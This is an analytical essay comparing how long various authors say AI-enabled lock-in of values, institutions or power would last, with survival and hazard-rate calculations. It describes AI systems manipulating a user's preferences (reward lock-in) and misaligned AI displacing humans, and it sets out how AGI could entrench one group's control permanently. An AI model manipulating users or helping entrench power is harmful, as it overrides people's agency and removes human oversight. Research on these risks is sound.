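# The time horizon of claims about AI-enabled lock-in

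## What does a lock-in claim say, and where does time enter it?

In writing about the long-term effects of artificial intelligence, "lock-in" means that some feature of society becomes very likely to persist, or that its long-run outcome becomes largely settled. Economists had already used the word for technologies that a market keeps even where something better might replace them. Their usual example, the QWERTY keyboard, is disputed. Writers on AI are concerned with larger features, such as a moral outlook, a constitution or a ruling group. They expect these features to last anywhere from decades to trillions of years, though many writers give no length.

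The philosopher William MacAskill works through an example in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research group Forethought. He supposes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and that one country, company, alliance or world government dominates everyone else militarily. This hegemon wants to fix a constitution for good, so it trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. The AGI might run the country itself, or every police and military robot might obey the constitution, watch for attempts to build disloyal machines, and defer to the AGI in disputes. The hegemon stores copies of the AGI in many places so that no single accident can destroy it. The working systems keep learning, so the hegemon also reloads the original version to check whether they have drifted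 from their original goals. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could call in Madison and Hamilton and question them.

Earlier rulers died, and their successors wanted other things. The laws those rulers wrote did not settle cases nobody had foreseen, and their soldiers could change sides. An AGI does not age, an exact copy of it preserves its judgement as well as its instructions, and machines can do the enforcing. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make this argument at length in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). How well the engineering holds up over very long periods is a separate question.

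Several different things might last in MacAskill's example. Value lock-in fixes what powerful actors aim at, institutional lock-in fixes the rules and organisations that govern, and power lock-in fixes who holds control. One kind can occur without another. A constitution that guaranteed elections for ever would preserve an institution while its office-holders changed. MacAskill allows that a global dictator might keep power indefinitely but change his mind about what to do with it. Values could also persist without a dictator, if each generation chose the preferences of the next and so passed on its own moral norms.

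The literature mixes these kinds of lock-in. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, warns that small groups could use AI surveillance, persuasion and weapons to hold on to control. It also warns that AI systems could entrench the moral defects of the period that trained them, as systems trained in the 1960s would have done. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse treat concentrated power as one route to lasting values, because the technologies that deliver the power may also let its holders entrench their views. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes an unintended, institutional lock-in, in which officials keep moving resources towards whatever AI-mediated information draws attention to, until human institutions can no longer contest how they are governed.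 The kind of lock-in an author means also affects the time horizon of the claim, because values can outlive the people who imposed them. MacAskill cares much more about whether values persist than about whether a particular regime does.

### The parts of a claim

One forecast from before the present debate happens to be unusually complete. On Econlib (2008) the economist Bryan Caplan quoted from his own book chapter on totalitarianism, in which he put at 5% the chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge during the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. The forecast does not depend on AI, but it has every part that a lock-in claim needs:

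- The feature is a world totalitarian government.
- The onset, the period in which the lock-in begins, is some time in the next thousand years.
- The horizon, the length of time for which the lock-in lasts, is a thousand years or more. (In AI evaluation "time horizon" means something else, the length of task that a system can complete.)
- The probability is 5%.
- The claim is about what will happen. Caplan is not merely saying that somebody could build such a government.

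Caplan's estimate uses a thousand years twice, once as the period in which the government might emerge and once as the minimum time it would then last. The 5% is the probability that both happen. A 50% chance that the government emerges and a 10% chance that it then lasts would give 5%, but so would a 10% chance that it emerges and a 50% chance that it then lasts. Which of these Caplan had in mind matters to anyone trying to prevent the outcome.

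Claims about AI are seldom this complete. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes small groups locking in their control "perhaps permanently", where "permanently" gives the horizon and "perhaps" the probability. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, the capacity for deliberation declines first, and decades later people who want to contest the values built into government find that they lack the means. The paper does not say how many years the lock-in itself would last.

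The difference between what is feasible and what is likely causes more trouble than the missing numbers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say their claims are mostly about feasibility. They argue that an institution could last for at least millions of years if AGI exists, people with large resources invest in making the institution stable, and most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set it up and let it defend itself. They leave open whether anyone would want this, and grant that perhaps almost no humans would choose to build an institution whose goals they could not later revise.

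MacAskill goes further, arguing that events within our lifetimes are reasonably likely to have effects this persistent, so he needs premises about motive. He argues that rulers have commonly tried to entrench themselves when they could, and that longer lifespans would give them a selfish reason to do so for longer. Doubt that any coalition would bind itself permanently is therefore an objection to MacAskill, but hardly one to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman. Both arguments are open to the objection that the goals of AI systems will inevitably drift.

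A single claim can also involve probability at two levels. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call an institution very stable if an observer far better informed than we are would give it a very high probability of persisting for a very long time. They imagine an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours but still cannot predict the weather or the exact DNA of future people. We know much less, so we can be unsure whether an institution is very stable in that sense. Calling it "50% likely to be very stable" means that, given what we know, there is an even chance that it would survive in nearly all possible histories, not that it would collapse in half of them.

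### "This century" is a starting date

When Karnofsky writes that lock-in could happen this century, he means that it could begin this century. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he uses "lock-in" for a situation in which the holders of power or the dominant ideologies stay in place indefinitely, "plausibly for billions of years". His companion piece, *Some additional detail on what I mean by "most important century"*, gives a rough probability. If people develop AI that automates scientific and technological progress this century, he sees at least a 25% chance that enough of the "locking in" will happen within the century to make it the most important one for all intelligent life in the galaxy. If lock-in then lasts for billions of years, the century in which it begins will be less than a ten-millionth of that time.

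Without that context, a reader can easily take "lock-in this century" to mean a regime that holds until 2100. That claim is far weaker, and much easier to believe on ordinary historical grounds. The two claims also rest on different evidence. To support his view that persistent effects are likely soon, MacAskill cites forecasts from the prediction platform Metaculus, which then put the chance of AGI at 77% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. These forecasts help estimate when an AGI-enforced constitution could first appear, but not how long one would survive. His own headline estimate, that the expected variance in the value of the future will shrink by about a third this century, likewise includes a date and an amount, but its only indication of duration is the word "future".

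One can accept everything Karnofsky says about this century while rejecting what he says about the billions of years after it. He considers a case without lock-in, in which advanced AI arrives this century, digital people or misaligned AI systems replace humans as the main force in events, and billions of years of unpredictable change follow. He would still call this the most important century for humanity, because it would be the last chance to shape the handover. He gives this weaker thesis at least even odds if the technology arrives.

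Lock-in need not begin on a single date. MacAskill describes a government that can entrench itself for only ten years, but uses that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". In that case, the point of no return may come before any technology exists that could keep a society stable for long. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a similar gradual process and conclude that there might be no sharp moment at which values lock in, even if the resulting values are extremely stable. In another of MacAskill's examples, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and AGI-enforced institutions then preserve its liberal principles, the Founding Fathers will have succeeded in steering the very long run. It is not obvious whether that lock-in would have begun in the eighteenth century or the twenty-first.

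### Four definitions

Authors also disagree about what "lock-in" means, which changes where time enters the claim. *The Precipice* (Ord 2020), a book on risks to humanity's long-term potential, describes an existential catastrophe as "getting locked into a bad set of futures": extinction, a collapse of civilisation from which nobody recovers, or an unrecoverable dystopia. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman quote Ord as defining lock-in by key aspects of civilisation's future being "almost impossible to change". This definition doesn't specify a length of time, but duration follows from the impossibility of change. If nobody can change something, it lasts until something outside anyone's control ends it.

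Defining lock-in by ability is difficult because one has to say whose ability counts. The AGI in MacAskill's example controls all the robots, so in that sense it could presumably stop enforcing the constitution at any moment. It never will, because its makers designed it not to want to. In early 2023, when *AGI and Lock-in* was already in circulation, Finnveden told Future Matters, a newsletter on longtermism, that with such systems it makes little sense to distinguish strongly between being unable to change something and being averse to changing it. MacAskill makes the same objection, and regards situations where the powerful could change course but won't as central cases of lock-in.

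*The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) has a related notion that partly avoids the difficulty. A change is "practically irreversible" if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it by the time it has occurred. The definition specifies whose ability to reverse the change matters. But it covers only their ability at the time of the change, so a better-equipped group could still undo it a generation later.

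Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in through uncertainty instead. A feature locks in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer outcomes have any real probability afterwards. The definition refers to both the moment when the uncertainty falls and the distant period when the outcome appears, but it doesn't restrict what happens in between. Suppose that four constitutions each have a 25% chance of being in force a million years from now, and some event raises the chance of one of them to 90%. Lock-in has occurred under this definition, even if the favoured constitution doesn't take effect for ten thousand years and each of the other three is in force before then.

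The definition therefore does not require any state of society to persist unchanged. In MacAskill's example, the United States and China compete for global dominance after superintelligence arrives. The winner's system of government might later change beyond recognition, but its victory could still have settled a great deal about where civilisation ends up. A society might also enter a permanent cycle of boom and bust, in which conditions keep changing but the range of possible histories is narrow. The authors add a stricter definition for values. After global value lock-in, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than was possible before, and are very unlikely to adopt any from outside it. The boundary of this set has to last, though values may change within it. The authors concede the awkward result that a society which has thought everything through and remains willing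 to change its mind counts as locked in just as much as one that rashly made its first guess permanent.

In the *Future Matters* interview, Finnveden put it more simply, saying that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for "a very large amount of time". This is a slightly different idea because it depends on duration. In the example of the four constitutions, none is in force throughout, so none is locked in by this definition, although the eventual outcome is nearly certain. By contrast, the temperature of the Earth does qualify, though no event had to remove any uncertainty about it. Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in risks, bases its own definition on Finnveden's wording and accepts this case as a "neutral" lock-in. Its formal version requires a feature to stay constant, within error bounds chosen case by case, from a time t₁ to a much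 later time t₂. It does not specify how much later, but the Great Wall of China qualifies at 2,600 years.

MacAskill calls the uncertainty definition the best he knows of, but he prefers the concept of persistent path-dependence. An effect shows persistent path-dependence if it could easily have failed to occur, if it lasts in expectation for a meaningful fraction of the time that civilisation lasts (assuming that this is long), and if it predictably changes the expected value of that civilisation even into the very distant future. The last condition excludes lasting effects that nobody could have judged in advance to be good or bad. To apply the second condition, one must already have a view of how long civilisation will last. An arrangement that lasts ten million years would span a tenth of the life of a civilisation that lasts a hundred million years, but only a hundred-thousandth of the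 life of one that lasts a trillion, so it could meet the condition in the first case and fail it in the second.

He made the change because he finds no sharp boundary around "lock-in". The uncertainty definition depends on "notable" and "significantly", and neither word has a fixed threshold. An event that cuts the plausible outcomes from a hundred to two surely counts, and one that leaves ninety-nine surely doesn't, but the cases in between differ only in degree. On his reading, lock-in is a large amount of predictable path-dependence, so two people can agree on every fact about a future regime, including the year it falls, and still disagree about whether it was locked in.

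## How long do different authors say a lock-in would last?

At the short end of the scale, a lock-in lasts only as long as one person's dealings with an AI system. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this "reward lock-in". Engineers usually train a system to maximise a reward function, a formula that scores its actions, and they treat the user's preferences as fixed. Carroll and colleagues let the preferences change, and let the system change them. One of the systems they consider maximises the expected value of

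Σ R_θ₀(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

s_t is the situation at step t, a_t is the system's action, and H is the number of steps. The subscript θ₀ is the user's state of mind at the start, so the system scores every later step by the user's initial preferences.

In their main example, the system can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist by exposing him to conspiracy theories. Bob never wants to see such material now, but would always want it once he became a conspiracy theorist. If the system learned his preferences when he already believed the theories, its best strategy is to keep showing them to him, and to draw him back if he stopped believing them. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he would ask for more. A system can also keep preferences fixed by preventing experiences that would change them. In a cooking game, a player who cares only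 about delivering plates would start to enjoy handling onions after trying it once, so a robot that serves the player's original taste blocks access to the onions, even when using them would raise the score.

Carroll and colleagues took the term "lock-in" from the debate about societies and applied it to one individual, whom the system keeps "unnaturally" in one state over the course of an interaction. In their set-up, the pressure on that person lasts as long as the system keeps serving their old preferences. They note that the individual and societal meanings might overlap if interactions were long enough and the system were pervasive across society, but they leave that case aside.

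Other technical papers use the word "lock-in" without specifying a duration. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) applies it to an AI model whose identity consolidates during training. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) defines it as the irreversible entrenchment of a belief, and models a group of N agents, human and artificial, who update their beliefs partly on one another's. If λ₁ and λ₂ are the trust that humans and AI systems place in each other, the critical point is (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. The group's belief converged on the truth when this product was 0.9, but settled on a falsehood in all 15 simulated runs when it was 1.1. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) applies the term to a scientific framework. AI makes research within the framework more productive, so researchers have more to lose by abandoning it. None of these definitions needs a number of years, because each describes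 a state that the people or systems inside it have no means or no incentive to leave.

### Years and decades

Kim, Lee and colleagues use "AI Lock-In" to mean reliance so heavy that people lose skills and cannot cope when the systems fail or fall into hostile hands. Their 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Position: AI Lock-In Is in Progress, and We Must Be Prepared*, argues that this is already emerging among individuals and whole countries. The abstract urges action before the dependence becomes "entrenched and irreversible", but doesn't say how long it would last. Dependence of this kind sounds as if it should last years or decades, and presumably its length would depend on how long people needed to relearn what they had forgotten.

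*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, a workshop paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, does contain years, but they measure the time until lock-in begins. Sahoo models the capacity of human institutions to contest the recommendations of AI systems. Each year that capacity, C, changes according to

C_{t+1} = C_t × (1 − δD_t − α·1[unused]).

D is the share of decisions about resources that institutions delegate without human deliberation. The last term applies only in years when the human capacity goes unused. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, citing research on how organisations lose knowledge. If institutions delegated all these decisions and never used their own capacity, they would lose 17% of it a year and have about 6% left after 15 years.

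In the simulations, capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. Registers for contesting decisions and guaranteed attention for high-impact problems delay this to between 25 and 35 years according to the text, though the accompanying chart shows 25 years, give or take four. Separately funded institutions for prevention delay it to about 38 years. Once capacity falls below that point, Sahoo expects the loss of human agency to be permanent, because rebuilding expertise would cost more than institutions competing with AI would rationally pay. The equation doesn't test this argument about incentives. The model assumes permanence, because capacity in the equation can stay level or fall but never rise.

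The paper comes closest to giving a duration in a simulation where values built into government systems in 2026 are still in force in 2050. By then, the welfare those systems deliver has diverged by 68% from what people have come to want. The simulated lock-in of values therefore lasts at least 24 years, and the paper does not estimate when it would end. The historical evidence for the model is weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and describes this as a fall from about 86% to about 52% of total federal spending. Those percentages cannot be right as stated, because the federal budget runs to trillions of dollars.

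### Centuries and millennia

Formation Research uses a time horizon of centuries, millennia or longer. It chose this horizon to identify a class of outcomes worth preventing, and does not predict that any particular regime will last that long.

Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more, though he acknowledges that this figure involves guesswork. He bases his case for its durability on twentieth-century history. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman report his argument that the succession of leaders was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, and that Soviet party members lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. Under a world government, there would be no freer countries to compare with. He therefore worries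 that fear of other catastrophes could lead countries to unite under a government that later turns totalitarian.

These are good reasons to think that a world totalitarian government would outlast the Soviet Union, which lasted about seven decades, but they don't support a figure of a thousand years over three hundred or ten thousand. Authors also disagree about how much the succession problem matters. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would hold power only four years longer if ageing were eliminated.

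In one article, the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours calls the same danger "stable totalitarianism", a regime that lasts "many millennia, or even in perpetuity". It puts the chance at below 1% over roughly the next century. It argues that foreign rivals, internal resistance and the problem of succession have so far kept any oppressive regime from lasting unchanged for much more than a century. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Kim dynasty had held North Korea for 76 when the article appeared. Advanced AI might remove all three obstacles by giving one state overwhelming military superiority, helping it find and crush opponents, and continuing to pursue a dictator's goals after the dictator's death.

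At first sight 80,000 Hours is far more optimistic than Caplan, but most of the gap comes from the different periods allowed for onset. If Caplan's 5% were spread evenly over ten centuries, the chance in any one of them would be about 0.5%, which is also below 1%. An even spread is a questionable assumption, since someone who expects transformative AI soon would put much more of the risk in the near future. The durations differ too. "Many millennia" is a stricter requirement than Caplan's thousand years, and elsewhere in the article a regime that holds on for "centuries or millennia" already counts as stable. A reader who wants to know what the 1% refers to has to choose between horizons that differ by a factor of ten or more. (The article also contains a 5% of its own, for the chance that a dictator who tries to entrench a regime succeeds, assuming that it is possible.)

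### Millions of years and beyond

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use millions of years in two ways, one of which is as a threshold for what to call lock-in. They call global value lock-in "permanent" only if it lasts until the civilisation ends, but they also find it useful to speak of value lock-in that ends earlier, as long as it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is. Their example is a lock-in that ends after a billion years, when civilisation from Earth meets aliens. Because this threshold is a choice of definition, nobody could show it to be false.

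They also claim that institutions run by AGI could pursue chosen values for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years. They argue that a world government run by loyal machines would not face the dangers that earlier states did. The Spanish and their allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century, Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lost a war after 12 years, and new technologies favoured new values. If the machine-run government kept backups in many places, only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy it. They think it could suppress attackers through surveillance. Natural disasters threaten civilisation mainly by throwing up enough dust to block the sun for a few years, and a prepared society of machines could use other sources of energy.

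This argument removes causes of collapse but does not imply a specific lifespan. With error correction, an institution that needs w computing operations must perform a number proportional to w log w to carry them out reliably. If governing for a million years took 10³⁰ operations, governing for a trillion would take 10³⁶. The logarithm would rise only from 30 to 36, so each operation would require a fifth more work. The work needed per operation to prevent random hardware errors therefore hardly depends on the time horizon, and cannot be used to estimate how long a lock-in would last.

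The authors base their numbers on astronomy. An institution that was content to stagnate could last for millions of years on Earth. The expansion of the Sun will end life here in a few billion years, so a longer lock-in would require space travel, and therefore some technological progress. Even then, it could be ended by hostile aliens, the eventual exhaustion of usable resources, or a physical event that disrupts the whole universe. The authors estimate that life in space could plausibly survive for "trillions" of years.

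Karnofsky reaches a figure of billions of years by a similar argument. He imagines a society of digital people, who exist as software. They would not have to age, would need few resources, and could soon fill the available space, after which no new generation would replace the old one. Whoever controlled the computers could program a virtual environment to reset itself whenever some key feature changed. He contrasts lock-in with change over "decades/centuries/millennia", so as he uses the term, a lock-in must last longer than millennia.

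Karnofsky's main doubt is about war, because a government with complete control at home could still be attacked. In an exchange over his earlier writing, the blog *Overcoming Bias* argued that competition between societies would keep the world changing. Karnofsky replies that competition might end. The first developer of AI that automates science could within months gain a lead equivalent to several centuries, the great powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack. If competition continued, he thinks its result could still be predictable, because the most aggressive and hardest-working digital beings would fill most of the galaxy. No government would have chosen that outcome, and rulers could come and go, but the character of the society would still be set for the long run. He calls this topic one of the less developed parts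 of his case and says he is far from confident in it.

MacAskill seldom gives a number, though he says that digital minds could keep their values unchanged for "potentially millions of years". More often he writes "indefinitely" or "an extremely long time", and his formal requirement is that a lock-in last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's life. He uses "lock-in escape velocity" to describe how short periods of secure power could lead to such long ones. If a government's periods of secure power start at ten years and keep doubling, 17 successes in a row take it past a million years, and another 20 take it past a trillion. With a 95% chance of success each time, it would reach a million years in about 42% of cases and a trillion in about 15%. These results depend on the doubling, because if each success added only ten more years, the government would need 100,000 of them to reach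 a million.

Ord's "unrecoverable" and the "perhaps permanently" of *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* are no more precise, and a lock-in described in these terms need not last longer than one described in years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use "permanent" to mean until the civilisation ends. If the civilisation died out after three centuries, a permanent lock-in in this sense would be shorter than the regime Caplan fears.

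### A third of the variance

MacAskill's estimate that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century concerns onset, though readers might mistake it for a statement about duration. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread, weighted by their probabilities. Writing V for the value of the future, a standard identity splits today's variance into two parts:

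Var(V) = E[Var(V | events to 2100)] + Var(E[V | events to 2100]).

On the natural reading of MacAskill's estimate, the century's events will remove, on average, one third of today's uncertainty, and two thirds will remain when the century is over.

This figure is consistent with quite different scenarios for this century. Suppose the future can only be good or bad, and each outcome now has a 50% chance. Events this century might have a one-in-three chance of settling the outcome completely and a two-in-three chance of changing nothing. Or they might be certain to shift the odds to about 79 to 21, in one direction or the other. Both cases cut the expected variance by a third, but only the first includes any chance of complete lock-in this century.

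MacAskill's estimate depends on duration only indirectly. A regime that disappeared without trace after a thousand years would barely affect the total value of a civilisation that lasted millions of years, and so would barely affect the variance. He must therefore mean effects that last for a large share of the future, however long that is. If he expected civilisation to last ten thousand years, effects lasting a few thousand could produce the same one-third reduction.

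The figure covers human extinction and disempowerment by AI as well as AI-enforced constitutions and dictators. MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to causes other than extinction and disempowerment, including concentrated power, immortality and the settlement of space, so these other causes must remove more than a sixth of today's variance this century. He presents the estimate as his own view and does not derive it from the mechanisms he discusses.

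### Comparing the claims

The table sets out the main claims from shortest to longest, with those that give no number at the end.

| Source | What lasts | Onset | Duration | Probability | Basis for the duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | One user's preferences | When the system learns them | An interaction with the system | None | How long the system serves the old preferences |
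| Formation Research | Any feature of the world | Open | Centuries, millennia or longer | None | A chosen threshold |
| Caplan | World totalitarian government | Within 1,000 years | 1,000 years or more | 5%, for onset and duration together | Reasons for durability, but a round number |
| 80,000 Hours | Totalitarian regime | Roughly the next century | "Many millennia, or even in perpetuity" | Below 1% | AI removes past causes of collapse; no calculation of length |
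| Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman | Values pursued by AGI-run institutions | Some time after AGI | At least millions of years, plausibly trillions | Mainly a claim of feasibility | Error correction and dominance, up to physical limits |
| Karnofsky | Holders of power, dominant ideologies | This century | Indefinitely, plausibly billions of years | No figure; "a real possibility" | Digital people, error correction, an end to military competition |
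| MacAskill | Mainly values | Within our lifetimes | A meaningful fraction of civilisation's life | "Reasonably likely" | Removal of past causes of change |
| Kim and colleagues | Dependence on AI | Already emerging | No number | None | Loss of skills |
| Sahoo | Human inability to contest AI-led government | After 15 to 20 years without countermeasures | Permanent | None | Cost of rebuilding human expertise |
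| Ord | A bad set of futures | Open | Unrecoverable | None in the definition | Follows from the definition |

Only the shortest and longest of these durations are based on an argument about when the lock-in would end. Carroll and colleagues say it ends when the system stops serving the old preferences, while Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman say it ends when the Sun expands, the resources run out or someone stronger arrives. An estimate between these extremes would need a cause of collapse that typically takes centuries or millennia to operate, and neither Caplan nor 80,000 Hours identifies one. Their reasons for thinking that a regime could last a thousand years are mostly reasons for thinking that it could last much longer, so the thousand-year figure is just a convenient cutoff.

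Lifespans in the middle of the scale are still plausible. A regime might have a small chance of collapsing each year from causes nobody has thought of, in which case a lifespan of a few thousand years would be ordinary. The argument for trillions of years assumes that the institution has dealt with every such cause, so it establishes only the longest lifespan that physics and rival powers would allow. An institution designed to last might typically fall far short of that limit.

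Most of the durations are also minimums, so the claims overlap. A totalitarian world government that lasted a billion years would count towards Caplan's 5% if it emerged within the next thousand years. Anyone who accepts his estimate must therefore give such a government a probability of 5% or less, but the estimate doesn't show how much less. This limit doesn't apply to the broader kinds of lock-in that concern Karnofsky and MacAskill, because a liberal constitution or a moral outlook could last just as long without a totalitarian government.

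## How does the chosen horizon decide whether an arrangement counts as locked in?

Suppose that a regime has a 0.1% chance of collapsing in any given year, however long it has already stood. Its chance of getting through one year is 99.9%, and its chance of getting through T years is 0.999 multiplied by itself T times. Statisticians call the probability per year that something ends, given that it has lasted until then, its hazard rate. When the hazard rate h is small and constant, the probability of surviving for T years is very nearly

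S(T) = exp(−hT).

With a constant hazard h, the regime is as likely to collapse in the next year after 900 years as it was in its first. Its average lifetime is 1/h, or 1,000 years here.

This regime has a 93% chance of lasting 74 years, the time from 2026 to 2100. It has a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 10,000. Someone who defines "lock-in" as lasting for the rest of the century would call it locked in. It would probably fall short of Caplan's standard of a thousand years, and it has practically no chance of lasting the millions of years that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have in mind.

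### The hazard rate that each horizon allows

To apply the phrase "very likely to persist", we have to put a number on it. If it means at least a 90% chance of lasting through the horizon T, then exp(−hT) must be at least 0.9, so the hazard rate h can be at most 0.105/T.

| Horizon | Highest yearly hazard that passes | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 74 years | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1 in 700 |
| 1,000 years | 1.05 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 9,500 |
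| 1 million years | 1.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 9.5 million |
| 1 billion years | 1.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 in 9.5 billion |
| 1 trillion years | 1.05 × 10⁻¹³ | 1 in 9.5 trillion |

Being 90% sure that a regime will last a thousand years requires believing that regimes of its kind last 9,500 years on average. The regime with the 0.1% hazard counts as locked in at the 74-year horizon but not at any other horizon in the table.

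The figure of 90% is arbitrary, but it matters much less than the horizon. Raising the required probability from 50% to 99% makes the limit on h about 70 times stricter, while moving the horizon from 74 years to a trillion makes it more than ten billion times stricter. The limit is still strict for weakly worded claims. Karnofsky says only that a lock-in could "plausibly" last for billions of years, which might mean no more than a 10% chance. Even a 10% chance of lasting one billion years requires a hazard of no more than about 1 in 430 million a year. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, lock-in is irreversible by definition, so the hazard has to be exactly zero, because any constant hazard above zero fails at some horizon.

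These limits apply to the total hazard from all causes. If a regime can fall to a coup, a war or a natural disaster, and these risks are independent, their hazard rates add up. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also allow claims that leave out some causes, for example that an institution is stable against everything except the decisions of certain people, such as voters. They judge it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years, but they exclude the chance of meeting alien civilisations. If aliens turned out to be common, a society could satisfy that claim and still have a much shorter expected life.

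### Which of two arrangements is safer?

Arrangement A has a 20% chance of failing in its first 50 years, and a hazard of one in a million a year after that. Arrangement B has a constant hazard of 0.2% a year. A might be an AI-enforced constitution that its enemies can overthrow only while its makers are still installing it, and B a dictatorship that runs the same modest risk of a coup every year. (For scale, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an estimate by Ord that natural disasters pose an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 this century, which also comes to one in a million a year.)

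B has an 86% chance of lasting 74 years, compared with 80% for A. Over 1,000 years, A's chance is still 80%, but B's falls to 14%. Their chances are equal at about 112 years. If both would be oppressive and a government could prevent only one, the choice would depend on the horizon. A government concerned with conditions in 2100 has slightly more reason to prevent B, while one concerned with the next thousand years should prevent A.

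Patients face the same kind of choice. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) interviewed people with operable lung cancer. Surgery may have offered them better odds of surviving five years than radiotherapy did, but it also carried a risk of immediate death. The patients were quite averse to that risk. When the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival data, radiotherapy appeared to be the better treatment for several of them, although five-year survival rates alone would have favored surgery.

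A's hazard also changes with age, so the result of the 90% test depends on when one applies it. At its founding, A fails for every horizon of 50 years or more, because it has only an 80% chance of surviving 50 years. If it survives those years, it then passes for any horizon up to about 105,000 years. It makes more sense to say that A locks in at year 50 than at its founding.

In MacAskill's "lock-in escape velocity", the hazard, or yearly risk that an arrangement ends, keeps falling. If a government has a 95% chance of surviving each period, and the periods start at ten years and double in length, its hazard starts at about 0.5% a year and halves each period. The government has a 71% chance of lasting 1,000 years, compared with 0.6% if the hazard stayed at its initial level.

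At its founding, this government does not pass the test even for 74 years, because its chance of lasting that long is 86%. After 30 years in power, it passes for the next 74 years. It does not pass for the next 1,000 years until it has ruled for about three centuries. Two observers with different horizons would therefore disagree about whether the government was locked in at its founding and about when the lock-in began.

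### When nobody knows the hazard rate

The discussion so far has assumed a known hazard rate, but nobody knows the rate for a regime that does not exist yet. Suppose there are even odds that it is 0.001 or 0.00000001 a year. The regime's chance of lasting a million years is practically zero at the higher rate and 99% at the lower one. The overall chance is therefore about 50%, almost equal to the probability that the lower rate is correct.

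The survival probability has to be calculated for each hazard rate separately and then averaged. Averaging the two rates first badly understates the chance of survival, because it gives a hazard of about 0.0005, and a regime with that hazard would have no realistic chance of lasting even 50,000 years.

This arithmetic makes precise the phrase "50% likely to be very stable", which Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use. Their well-informed observer would know which of the two hazard rates applied, and so would put the institution's chance of survival at either 99% or practically zero. Our 50% is the chance that the observer's figure would be 99%. The institution therefore fails the 90% test for a million years on our information, but has an even chance of passing on the observer's. A definition of lock-in that refers to probability has to specify whose probability it means, or the same institution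 can count as both locked in and not locked in at the same horizon.

A known hazard of about 7 in 10 million a year would also give a 50% chance of lasting a million years. However, the chance of lasting ten million years is 0.1% with the known hazard and 45% with the even odds.

Credence can also be spread over many possible hazard rates. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used survival probabilities to discount rewards that might never arrive, and the same mathematics applies to regimes that might not last. According to *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018), which explains this work, Sozou gave the unknown hazard rate an exponential distribution, in which higher rates are steadily less probable. If the average of this distribution is k, the survival probability becomes 1/(1 + kT), which falls much more slowly than exponential decay. The table compares a known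 hazard of 0.1%, an exponential distribution of hazards with the same average, and the even odds described above.

| Chance of lasting | Hazard known to be 0.1% | Exponential spread, average 0.1% | Even odds on 0.1% and 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 years | 93% | 93% | 96% |
| 1,000 years | 37% | 50% | 68% |
| 10,000 years | Under 0.01% | 9% | 50% |
| 1 million years | Practically zero | 0.1% | 50% |
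| 1 billion years | Practically zero | 0.0001% | 0.002% |

Over 74 years the three cases are nearly the same, so someone with a short horizon can ignore the uncertainty and use a single best guess. Over longer periods the uncertainty dominates, and at a million years the result depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks extremely low hazard rates are.

With the even odds, the chance of survival hardly changes between 10,000 years and a million, so an author who held this view could say "indefinitely" without specifying a horizon and lose little. With the exponential spread, each tenfold increase in a long horizon cuts the chance roughly tenfold, so omitting the horizon matters a great deal. The omission is harmless only if regimes fall into two distinct groups, those that ordinary causes will eventually bring down and those that have eliminated nearly all such causes. *AGI and Lock-in*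 suggests a division like this, but it would disappear if many regimes eliminated only some causes of collapse.

The longer a regime survives, the more likely it is to have the low hazard. An observer who initially gives the low hazard a 50% probability should raise it to only 52% after seeing the regime reach its 74th year, to 73% after 1,000 years, and to more than 99.9% after 10,000. Survival to 2100 would therefore be very little reason to expect the regime to last a million years.

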